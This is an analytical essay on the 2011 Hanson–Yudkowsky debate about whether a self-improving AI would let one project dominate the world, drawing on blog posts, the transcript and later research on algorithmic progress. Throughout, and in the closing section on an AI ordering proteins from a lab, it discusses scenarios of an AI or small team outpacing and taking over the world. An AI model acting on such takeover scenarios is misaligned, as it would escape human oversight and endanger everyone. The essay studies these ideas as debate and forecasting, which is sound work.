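# The 2011 Hanson–Yudkowsky Debate on Intelligence Explosion at Jane Street Capital

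## What was debated at Jane Street in June 2011, and how did it come about?

On 29 June 2011 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of machine intelligence for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. They disagreed about who would gain if machines became better than people at designing machines. Yudkowsky thought that the first project to build such a machine would probably end up controlling most of the world. Hanson thought that the gains would spread through the whole economy, as they had after earlier major advances in technology. They had already argued the question at length in 2008 on a blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the blog posts and a transcript of the debate as an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky,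 2013).

The debate concerned an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than any person at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for a fast and local version of it. In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else, and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

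Foom depends on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky's example was an AI whose programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is like any other programming job, except that the AI's own memory uses the old method. The AI can install the new method in itself, which makes it slightly better at the next job.

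Yudkowsky compared the effect to interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects $10 after one year, $20 in total after two and $30 after three, so the total grows linearly (y = mt). If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, returns grow in proportion to what is already there (dy/dt = my), so growth is exponential. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could describe a real AI by solving such equations, and he drew only a qualitative conclusion. Either each improvement yields too little to lead to another and progress stops, as when a compiler run on its own code speeds up only once, or improvements lead to more improvements and progress keeps accelerating. A moderate pace in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

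"Fast" and "local" are separate claims. Growth is local if one project gains far more than everyone else, and global if the whole economy gains together. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that most critics of foom attacked the speed, while Hanson attacked the locality. Hanson also expected fast growth. Extrapolating from past changes in the growth rate, he expected that after the next change the world economy would double every week to month.

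### The argument on Overcoming Bias

In 2011 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to his author page at *Reason* magazine. Yudkowsky was a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, and worked on "Friendly AI", the problem of building a machine intelligence with benevolent goals. Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias until 2009, when Yudkowsky left for a new site, LessWrong.

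Hanson dates their exchange on the blog to June through December 2008. Each man published a first post on 23 June, and most of the exchange took place from 12 November onward. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts on the emulation of human brains, and James Miller contributed one on the economics of "billion dollar bots". In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander counted himself among thousands of people who read the exchange.

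Hanson opened the November round with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can undercut and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s with the explicit aim of using better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson asked why, if nobody believes in UberTool, anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

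On 18 November, in *Setting The Stage* (2008), Hanson listed what he took to be common ground. There were seven points, though a later summary in the ebook, by Kaj Sotala, drops the fourth and so has six:

1. Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry a risk, with almost no precedent, and deserves thought now.
2. It could come from programmers writing it directly, with a few big insights and many small ones, or from emulations of real human brains.
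3. It will probably arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not point strongly to the next few decades.
4. Many people talk nonsense about the subject, and the sensible response is to ignore them, since believing the reverse of what they say is no better.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, above all from probability theory, can do better than trend lines and rough analogies.
6. Long-run historical trends offer hints about the future, but weak ones.
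7. Somebody should be working out how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

Because they agreed on so much, little of the later debate concerned whether any of this was worth discussing. They differed modestly over the second point. Hanson expected whole-brain emulation to come first, in roughly two to six decades. An emulation, or "em", is a working computer model made by scanning a particular person's brain. Yudkowsky expected "hand-coded" AI to come first, which was both men's term for AI that programmers write directly.

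Their large disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%". Yudkowsky gave a higher figure in the comments, above 70% for the next century, and Hanson agreed that this made the disagreement substantial. The figures are not quite comparable, because Hanson had described the sudden rise of one hand-coded program, while the comments were about any event by 2108 that would make an AI's friendliness matter, which is a broader and vaguer category.

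Hanson attributed the disagreement to method. He used concepts that economists had tested over decades of work on growth, while Yudkowsky used concepts of his own that few other people had tried out. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky needed to show how those concepts led to the conclusion that a single AI would suddenly become powerful. When Yudkowsky did not immediately offer an argument, Hanson wrote one for him. He argued on Yudkowsky's behalf that a machine can rewrite its own source code, which people cannot do with their brains, so it improves faster than they do, and faster still as it gets smarter, and that a system with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes any rival, however far behind it starts. Yudkowsky answered that his thesis had a different form. He would fit curves to the whole history of evolution and human invention, then ask what happens to those curves once the thing being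 improved is also doing the improving.

### The event, its date and the motion

The Jane Street event was private, and the moderator is not named in the transcript. Audience members wrote down which side they favoured before the debate and voted again at the end. Yudkowsky and Hanson each had five minutes to open. They then spent most of the session questioning each other and taking questions from the audience. When the moderator called time, each man summed up.

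Sources disagree about the day of the debate. The ebook dates the transcript 29 June 2011, which was a Wednesday. This fits *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), a post of Sunday 3 July in which Hanson wrote that the debate had taken place "on Wednesday". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* on the LessWrong Wiki gives the date as "Wednesday June 30 2011", which cannot be right because 30 June was a Thursday.

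The debate is well documented. Hanson linked to a crude audio file in his post, and a better video was available by 14 July. In 2012 Chris Hallquist published a *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which consists mostly of Yudkowsky's remarks and omits false starts and verbal filler, so it gives mostly one side of the argument and reads more smoothly than the debate sounded. The full transcript is chapter 58 of the ebook.

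The exact wording of the motion is uncertain. When the moderator asked for it, Yudkowsky had forgotten it and Hanson supplied it from memory. Hanson's version was that, compared with the industrial and farming revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world". In the post four days later, the first movers "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Yudkowsky argued for the motion, and the word "much" makes the second version harder to defend. The audience voted on a still looser version. The moderator said a vote in favour meant believing that first movers would gain a large lead relative to those of the two earlier revolutions.

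All these versions of the motion are comparative, so the bar depends on what counts as a first mover. The bar is high if the first mover in industry was northern Europe, but if it was one city or one inventor, a single AI company could clear it with a few per cent of the world economy, which is far short of foom. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* argued nearly this, comparing Larry Page of Google to James Watt and finding the motion obviously true. Others objected that Google had not been founded at the start of any such revolution. On stage, neither debater used the easier reading. Yudkowsky described the motion as a choice between "a very small nucleus" with control of all the resources and a future in which a large part of civilisation takes part, and Hanson attacked the motion on those terms.

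The motion did not cover three related questions. One was whether machine intelligence would come at all, which both men took for granted. Another was how fast growth would be. Hanson repeated in his closing remarks that the world as a whole might grow very quickly. The third was whether the outcome would be good for people. Yudkowsky noted at the end that even an explosion shared among many projects could go badly for those with biological brains that nobody could upgrade.

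### The opening statements

Yudkowsky spent much of his five minutes on the word "singularity", which he thought had picked up too many meanings. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had used it for the point beyond which he could no longer imagine the future, because minds smarter than his would be shaping it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularized it as a name for accelerating technological change. Yudkowsky said that his institute did not depend on any acceleration, and that several people close to it, including its donor Peter Thiel, thought there had been none. He said progress at any speed would eventually lead to AI. His main point was that intelligence is the source of every other technology, so changing it would have far greater effects than faster cars or a cure for cancer.

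Yudkowsky then described the scenario he and his colleagues had in mind as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted stealing. A small team, much like the AI teams of 2011, reaches some deep new insights. It combines them with other researchers' published work, works in private for a while, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The intelligence explosion starts in that one place. He offered little evidence for this in the opening, and called Hanson the scenario's strongest critic by about an order of magnitude.

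Hanson began by conceding that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody ought to be working on that possibility, and that Yudkowsky seemed a good candidate. But he disagreed about how likely it was. To win, the AI in the basement would have to outcompete the entire rest of the world as it grew, and the rest of the world has a very long accumulation of inventions behind it. Hanson said this kind of scenario makes wonderful fiction but doesn't happen. He compared it to an old James Bond film, in which the villain has an island, minions in matching jumpsuits and many devices that nobody else has thought of. The extreme case is Captain Nemo in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*, who invents the submarine, undersea cities and nuclear weapons with only a handful of helpers.

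His evidence was history. He knew of three occasions on which growth had suddenly become a hundred or more times faster, and he asked how much the first mover had gained in each:

- **Humans**, about two million years ago in the dates he gave in 2008. Whatever was new about them, perhaps language, they displaced their rivals entirely. The rivals had almost no way to copy them, trade with them or be useful to them.
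- **Farming**, about ten thousand years ago. Hanson called the result roughly an even split between the first farmers, who spread out and took territory, and the locals who copied them and interbred with them.
- **Industry**, about two hundred years ago. Edinburgh had an early lead and did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, but it needed a large economy around it, and other regions could copy what it did.

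So the first mover's advantage had shrunk each time, and Hanson saw no reason for the next jump to reverse the pattern. Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, especially when one is known mainly from bones and stone tools. Hanson himself described the three events in a 2013 post as "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior".

Yudkowsky did not dispute the history, but he said that putting an intelligence explosion in the same class as farming and industry assumed part of the answer. He asked instead whether the next big change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or more like the Industrial Revolution. This is a serious reply because the winner did take everything in the first entry on Hanson's own list. Choosing between the two comparisons requires a view of what humans had that chimpanzees lacked, and whether a small team could find more of it.

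## Does intelligence come from a few deep insights or from a mass of accumulated knowledge?

Hanson thought the whole dispute depended on this question. On stage he said a mind's power comes from its architecture and its content. Architecture is the general design that determines how well it learns and thinks about any subject, and content is the particular knowledge, skills and routines it holds. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he wrote that the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into architecture are. If several very powerful insights remain, a team that finds one can set off Good's feedback loop, because its AI looks for the next insight faster than all the teams who share their results, and within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world. If the remaining insights are small, no single discovery helps a team very much.

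### Yudkowsky's case for a few insights

Yudkowsky began with the size of the human genome. He said that it comes to about 750 megabytes, that at least 90% of it is junk, and that its 30,000 or so genes have to specify the whole body, not just the brain. He thought this made the brain a simpler artefact than Windows Vista, and unlikely to contain a thousand deep mathematical principles. He guessed that researchers still lacked "about ten more insights", each about as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this guess on comparing what an encyclopedia of cognitive science could and couldn't explain, and he admitted that the argument was mostly intuition.

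The genome supports a weaker conclusion than this. Ten per cent of 750 megabytes is still 75 megabytes, enough for a great many small tricks. The genome also contains nothing that a person learns after birth, and Hanson thought learned knowledge was what mattered.

The comparison with chimpanzees is stronger. They share about 95% of our DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and have almost exactly the same brain areas. The two lines split about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built complicated new machinery. Yet chimpanzees have no science and take no part in the economy. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in architecture had let humans produce in hours the kind of content that took evolution millions of years. Chimpanzees have skills of their own, such as fishing for ants with a stick, but their different experience doesn't make them better than people at any branch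 of science. He also mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up some human abilities by watching researchers try to teach his mother, but who did not go on to do science.

Yudkowsky thought the design of the human mind left plenty of room for improvement. People commonly fail the Wason selection task, a short puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. He guessed that a trading firm would fall in the rankings if its staff lost thirty IQ points, a tiny difference compared with adding a new brain area. He also argued that learning may have a master trick, as science did with the experimental method. Chemists and biologists both used that method, and once people had it they developed the specialised skills quickly.

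Yudkowsky's last argument was about speed. He compared a laptop chip running at two billion cycles a second with neurons running at about two hundred, and spoke of a machine a million times faster, though the ratio is ten million. At a millionfold speedup, a year of thinking takes about 31 seconds, as he said, but the roughly 2,400 years since Socrates take about 21 hours, not the eight he gave. A bigger problem than these errors is that the comparison is loose, because a chip performs a few simple operations per cycle while billions of neurons work at once. He conceded that the first working AI might do arithmetic immensely faster than people but basic research a bit slower.

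Hanson did not dispute that machines would be fast. He pointed out that every AI team can buy fast chips and write programs that can modify their own code, so neither advantage puts one team ahead of another.

### Hanson's six replies

In his post, Hanson listed and answered six arguments he understood Yudkowsky to have made. The last was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can work on any subject.

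| Yudkowsky's argument | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| A common IQ factor runs through people's mental abilities. | Clever people having children together could produce this correlation. So could abilities that help one another, or some general resource in brain chemistry. There is little reason to think that people with high IQs have a design feature that others lack. |
| People make many specific errors of reasoning. | Any mind trades accuracy against speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in typical real choices. Cheaper computing will buy more reliability without a new design. |
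| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated culture, with the help of language, free hands and wider ranges. Culture pays little until it passes a threshold, so a small difference can explain the result without any big advantage in architecture. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Nor can people with low IQs, who have the same architecture. Chimpanzees are clever enough for simple jobs but, like most animals, refuse to take orders. |
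| The invention of science brought progress in many fields. | Science needed enough people in contact with one another. Others had probably tried something similar on too small a scale. Nobody's brain had to change. |
| AGI researchers work on architectures and share little content. | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights. Universities also discourage the large team projects that would combine a lot of content. |

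The reply on IQ is good, and its best support came from Yudkowsky. He had explained that if a piece of mental machinery needed ten genes, and each gene were present in half the population, only 0.1% of people would have all ten. So everyone must share the same complex parts, and differences in IQ must come from something else. This leaves Yudkowsky with the weaker point that small differences between minds can have large effects.

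Hanson's appeal to domestication is much less convincing. Chimpanzees may not sweep floors because they aren't domesticated, but that doesn't explain why they make no discoveries. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson answered that some jobs in a laboratory need little intelligence.

Hanson gave a better answer when he granted that something had changed in humans and asked how many more changes of that kind were possible. Culture might have required one change in the brain, after which the gains came from accumulated knowledge. He thought that if a group of people with somewhat better brains lived alone in a forest, the rest of us would outcompete them because we have so much more to build on. The human–chimpanzee gap is a single case, so it shows that a small biological change can have an enormous effect, but not whether another such change is possible.

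### Hanson's case for content

Hanson compared a mind to New York City. Someone could list the city's design flaws, such as badly placed roads and subways, and lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. New York is valuable because many people are already there doing many specific things, and he thought a mind was powerful for a similar reason. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

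Hanson gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

1. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Locomotives, for instance, got faster and more efficient in little steps. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and "intelligence" covers nearly every mental task.
2. Whatever was new about the first humans did not immediately let them support a larger population. It only raised the rate at which that ability grew, and farming and industry did the same. Hanson inferred that all three changes were mainly better ways of spreading innovations.
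3. Older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones.
4. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could modify itself and had a simple, elegant architecture that Yudkowsky admired. Its growth slowed and stopped. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn.
5. Most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Recent ones, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, also owed much to combining many small contributions.

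Part of this case depends on how Hanson distinguished architecture from content. He said on stage that if an architecture consists of a million little pieces, it is "kind of" content. By that definition, any progress made in small steps counts as content, even if every step improves the general design. The underlying disagreement is therefore about the size of the steps.

The innovation research is good evidence about technology in general, but it applies to AI only if AI resembles other technologies. Yudkowsky did not dispute the pattern of small gains. He expected an AI to follow the same pattern eventually, but only after some very large early insights.

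The fourth reason led to the sharpest exchange about evidence. After Eurisko, Lenat had turned to Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world entered by hand. Yudkowsky said in the debate transcript (Hanson and Yudkowsky) that Cyc was supposed to take in lots of knowledge and then go foom, and that "it totally didn't". Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. In his post he conceded that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. This is a weak defence, since without a figure for "enough" no failure could count against the theory. But Eurisko is weak evidence for either man's view, because a program that stalls may lack knowledge, or its architecture may not be as good as it looked.

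### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a superhuman level at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. It used a single neural network to propose moves and judge positions, while its predecessor had used a separate network for each. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. Players had built up Go knowledge over centuries, and the program improved when its designers discarded all of it. Computer Go had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond any human in about two years, with no recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not predicted such speed and would have lost money betting against it, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

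Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and said he had never claimed that no more would be found. He had argued that a system as broad as an economy would need complex combinations of these tools, and that most of the work would go into the details. He said the best evidence would be how complex broad artificial systems turned out to be, once any existed.

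The exchange did little to settle the question. Go has fixed rules and a program can play unlimited practice games, so it can make its own content. AlphaGo Zero showed, as Yudkowsky said, that a program can do without human knowledge under those conditions. Few jobs meet those conditions, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

### Language models

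Much broader systems arrived within a few years. A large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Most such models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, and nearly the same design also handles images and speech. Developers don't have to build separate modules for subjects such as law and chemistry. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a simpler architecture and generalised further than he had argued in his debate with Hanson.

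In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. Language models needed vastly more computing power, as Hanson's fifth reason would suggest, and a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky did expect an AI to absorb the internet, but in his scenario programmers first find the insights and build a mind that can understand what it reads. Language models got most of their general ability from training on the text itself.

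This seems to support Hanson's emphasis on content, but it fits his position awkwardly. He had admired Cyc, whose staff entered its knowledge piece by piece, while a language model acquires knowledge through one general procedure. Yudkowsky had told him on stage that his argument required not only that content be important but also that there be "no master trick to learning or producing content". Predicting text on a huge scale is at least a good trick for learning content.

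People who have revisited Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions disagree about who did better. One writer who scored them in 2023 put Hanson slightly ahead. The writer credited Yudkowsky for doubting Cyc and for expecting AI before brain emulations, and Hanson for expecting AI designs to converge and for stressing computing power, but found the evidence on the number of insights unclear. Readers objected to several of these judgments. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have made much progress with the transformer paper and the hardware they already had. Others disagreed about GPT-4, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as a hundred or so small improvements on GPT-3. One reader thought the difference was mostly computing power, plus two new ideas at most.

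### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Researchers can measure part of this. They define algorithmic progress as the fall in the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F according to

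C = k log F + b,

where k is the return on extra computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 on average, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate is rough. It takes k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the possible range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

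A total like this cannot show how many ideas went into it. A sixfold gain could come from one insight or from two hundred compounding improvements of just under 1% each.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to split the total gain among individual design changes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They undid design changes in small language models and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

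By contrast, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it, grew as models got bigger. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10^22 training operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers. A better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more data gave another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

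This result supports Yudkowsky on the size of the steps and weakens Hanson's third reason. The transformer was largely a rearrangement of older ideas, including the attention mechanism at its centre, yet it mattered more than everything else on the list combined. The result calls for caution because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the extrapolation is long. An earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Many small improvements could account for some or all of it. Even if they accounted for all of it, the two large steps would still make up about seven-tenths of the gain on the same scale.

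Better data could also fill the gap, which would fit Hanson's view better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with those in public training data over about the same period. The data went from a filtered set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole internet. Patel and Han say that a "naive" reading of their result would credit most progress from 2019 to 2024 to better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress, and that a handful of scale-dependent changes account for much of the measured gain. These findings are compatible with a few large insights, because GPT-2 was already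 a transformer, so a comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the largest step.

The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which counts against the "brain in a basement" scenario. In the smallest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and all the later changes they tested reduced the compute needed by a combined factor of less than ten. A small team that had found the transformer on its own would have seen a useful but unremarkable improvement, and might not have recognised its importance. Most of the value went to organisations that could afford to train very large models.

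## Would one project pull far ahead of everyone else?

Even if a few large insights remain to be found, a single project may not find them first or keep them to itself. In the debate transcript printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky separated two questions. The first was whether a mind could be so much better than ours that it could take over the world if sent back to 2011. The second was who would build it, in what order, and whether the builders would trade insights along the way. He accused Hanson of switching between the two, sometimes arguing that no such gap in ability existed or that nobody could cross it, and sometimes that the world would cross it together.

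Hanson accepted that such a mind was possible. When an audience member asked whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world, he said he had no doubt that it could. He thought one the size of a mobile phone probably could too. His arguments about architecture mainly supported his answer to the second question, but they can sound like arguments against powerful minds, which explains the charge. If a powerful mind needs a million small improvements, they will probably come from many people in many places, and one team will find it hard to collect them all.

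### Fast growth that everyone shares

Hanson also expected fast growth, but he thought everyone could share it. Near the end, a questioner asked why a brain running at twenty times normal speed would not lead to a local foom. Hanson answered that if every team's emulations run twenty times faster than a human brain, and no team can run them more cheaply than the others, the whole economy speeds up and nobody pulls ahead.

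Yudkowsky replied that AI research did not look like an economy. Projects in 2011 wrote their own code, occasionally imported a published library, and used very little of one another's content. He compared them to species, which share genes only among their own members. Hanson thought this was typical of researchers building demonstrations and would change once there was an industry. The first carmakers did not have to fit their cars to filling stations and repair shops, but later ones did, and he expected makers of intelligent machines to face similar pressure to adopt common standards.

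A woman in the audience asked Hanson whether a long series of improvements would quickly look like one or two if each made the next easier. Hanson answered that what mattered was how widely the improvements were spread. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people help to improve it. So he could accept her point about speed and still deny that one team alone would benefit. But his answer assumes that a team gains more from everyone else's improvements than from its own. If most of the useful work happens inside one project, small steps can still produce a local explosion.

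Yudkowsky made the same point in his closing remarks by comparing AI projects to nuclear piles. On Hanson's view, he said, no single pile goes critical because each contributes only a tiny part of the thinking that goes into AI. Yudkowsky doubted that the world's thinking combines that well. He argued that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers but not the rate of progress, and that four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, whose brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. A machine that could enlarge its own mind might therefore outdo a much larger group of people who have to communicate in words. The comparison shows that brains combine poorly through conversation, but AI projects may combine better because they can exchange working code.

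### Can a project keep its secrets?

In a 2008 post, Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. He wrote that a lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins help a firm win again. It shrinks when competitors need one another's products, share standards, or learn about one another's work. He attributed the smaller first-mover advantages in farming and industry mainly to this last factor, leakage. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work.

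On stage, Hanson's main example of leakage was Silicon Valley. A software company that moves there knows that departing employees will take some of its secrets with them, and accepts this because it will learn from other companies the same way. Yudkowsky called this a lesser form of publication. He had asked for an example of a group of firms, such as three leading trading firms, that deliberately exchange all their innovations only with one another. As far as he could see, research was either published or proprietary. He invited the audience to correct him if such a group existed, and the transcript records no example.

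When Yudkowsky said that a firm could keep its secrets if it spent a bit more money, Hanson asked why firms didn't do so. Yudkowsky answered that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, did and succeeded. Two years later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of its documents. But the NSA had kept a great deal hidden for decades, so the example still gives Yudkowsky some support. Hanson's better argument was that a country usually gains more by sharing a technology than by hiding it, though he granted that a country in a total war should hide one with a direct military use. Yudkowsky thought this was only as plausible as an economic proof that wars never happen.

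A project can also avoid much of the disadvantage of working alone by reading other groups' research without publishing its own. Yudkowsky said that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would release theirs. When someone asked whether the team in the basement would publish anything before it was ready to take over the world, he said there were no plans for windows in the basement. Such a team misses only what other companies learn from one another privately, so Hanson's argument is strong only if companies share a lot of knowledge this way.

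In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson further conceded that a single firm can often innovate well with a small team that shares little. But he wrote that a large nation would hurt itself badly by shutting out other nations' ideas. He thought an AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would resemble a nation more than a product.

Secrecy gives a team a larger advantage when progress depends on a few big insights than when it depends on many small ones. Hanson described two teams that each have thirty insights the other lacks. If each insight makes a team 3% more productive, all thirty make it about 2.4 times as productive (1.03^30), but the other team has gained just as much. If chance divided the sixty insights between them, the luckier team would typically have six to eight more, making it 20 to 25% more productive than the other. But if one insight was worth as much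 as all sixty together, the team that found it would be almost six times as productive as the other. An audience member objected that a single idea is easier to leak than a huge, interconnected database. Hanson replied, "But when?" The idea may leak eventually, but the team that found it keeps its advantage until then.

### The case that Hanson granted

Hanson himself raised one scenario in which a single project might suddenly gain a large lead. This was whole-brain emulation, which he considered the most likely route to machine intelligence. An emulation that is almost right doesn't work at all, but whoever gets one working can run many copies, each as capable as the person whose brain was emulated. Hanson compared this to decoding a signal from aliens, which would be noise until somebody worked out the code and would then reveal many technical secrets. Yudkowsky compared an almost-right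 emulation to a telephone number with 90% of its digits correct, which doesn't reach the person at all.

The size of the lead depends on the hardware overhang, which is the cheap computing power already available when the software is ready. If one emulation needs a billion dollars' worth of computers, its maker gets one worker for a billion dollars. If it needs only a thousand dollars' worth, the same billion buys a million workers before any other project has one.

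An emulation needs three technologies: a scanner, a model of how brain cells work, and enough computing power. Hanson thought that the order in which they became ready would decide how dangerous the situation was:

- If computing power comes last, the first emulations are expensive and give their owner little economic power. Hanson expected this, which is why he thought a sudden lead relatively unlikely.
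- If scanning comes last, everyone can see the final step coming, and a large consortium will probably form to pay for it.
- If modelling comes last, nobody can predict when it will succeed. One team may solve it while cheap computers are already waiting, and Hanson considered this the more disruptive case.

Hanson gave no evidence on stage that computing would be the last to be ready. The scenario also weakens his general case, because it shows he accepted a local jump wherever a technology has a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI would have such a threshold too. He expected one project to cross it much as the ancestors of humans had, while everyone else was still working with brains they could not modify.

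### Would a 10% advantage be enough?

Yudkowsky also cited an argument he attributed to Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the 2008 exchange. It held that if one company's emulations run 10% faster than anyone else's, every customer will buy from that company, and it will soon control the whole market. Yudkowsky immediately mentioned contrary evidence from a recent study, which he thought was by the consulting firm McKinsey. It had found that productivity varied fivefold between factories, and that the less efficient ones still took ten years to go out of business. Hanson had written about the study on his blog a few days before.

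Hanson replied that products differ in many ways, that it is hard to be better in all of them, and that even being twice as good at one thing is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient".

He may have conceded too quickly, because factories are a poor comparison. The owner of an efficient factory has to build more factories to replace rivals, while a software company can copy its product and needs only more computers. But a company that won every customer would still not control the world. If its emulations were 10% faster, it could charge only about 10% more than its closest rival before customers began to leave. To turn a small advantage into a large one, it would have to use its emulations to improve the next generation faster than its rivals could.

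### How much is a year's lead worth?

Late in the debate, an audience member asked whether one project was more likely to pull far ahead if a machine could go quickly from a tenth as effective as people to ten times as effective. Yudkowsky thought so. Hanson said it depended on how fast everything else was changing, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

An economy that doubles every fifteen years grows by about 5% in a year (2^(1/15) ≈ 1.047). One that doubles every month grows by a factor of 4,096 (2^12). A machine that becomes a hundred times more effective in a year grows much faster than the first economy but more slowly than the second. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that if all other speeds stay the same, faster improvement in a machine makes local growth more likely.

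The same figures can also support Yudkowsky, although he didn't use them this way. Suppose a rival repeats everything the leader does a year later. The leader is 5% ahead if growth doubles its size every fifteen years, and 4,096 times as large if growth doubles it every month. Hanson himself expected future growth at about the monthly rate, so a delay that hardly matters today could become decisive unless discoveries also spread much faster. In his own example, they do. Somebody makes a 1% improvement every day and everyone gets it at once, so after a year everyone is about 38 times better off and nobody is ahead. Such instant sharing is believable if anyone can copy the programs, but much less so if companies guard their work.

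### Factories and stock exchanges

One audience member doubted that thinking faster would be enough. To make all the money in the world, a machine would have to deal with every exchange and learn the faults in each one's systems, partly by calling the people who work there. To win a war, it would need mines and factories, and a tank factory would take a long time to build however fast the machine thought.

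Yudkowsky answered with a story about two aliens watching the first humans. One alien says that intelligence won't help the humans, because their brains can't control ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, so they can't grow new limbs or spit venom. Humans built factories instead, and did so far faster than evolution had produced ribosomes. An AI might likewise build its own infrastructure instead of using ours. Yudkowsky suggested that it could work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a laboratory, and receive the proteins in seventy-two hours.

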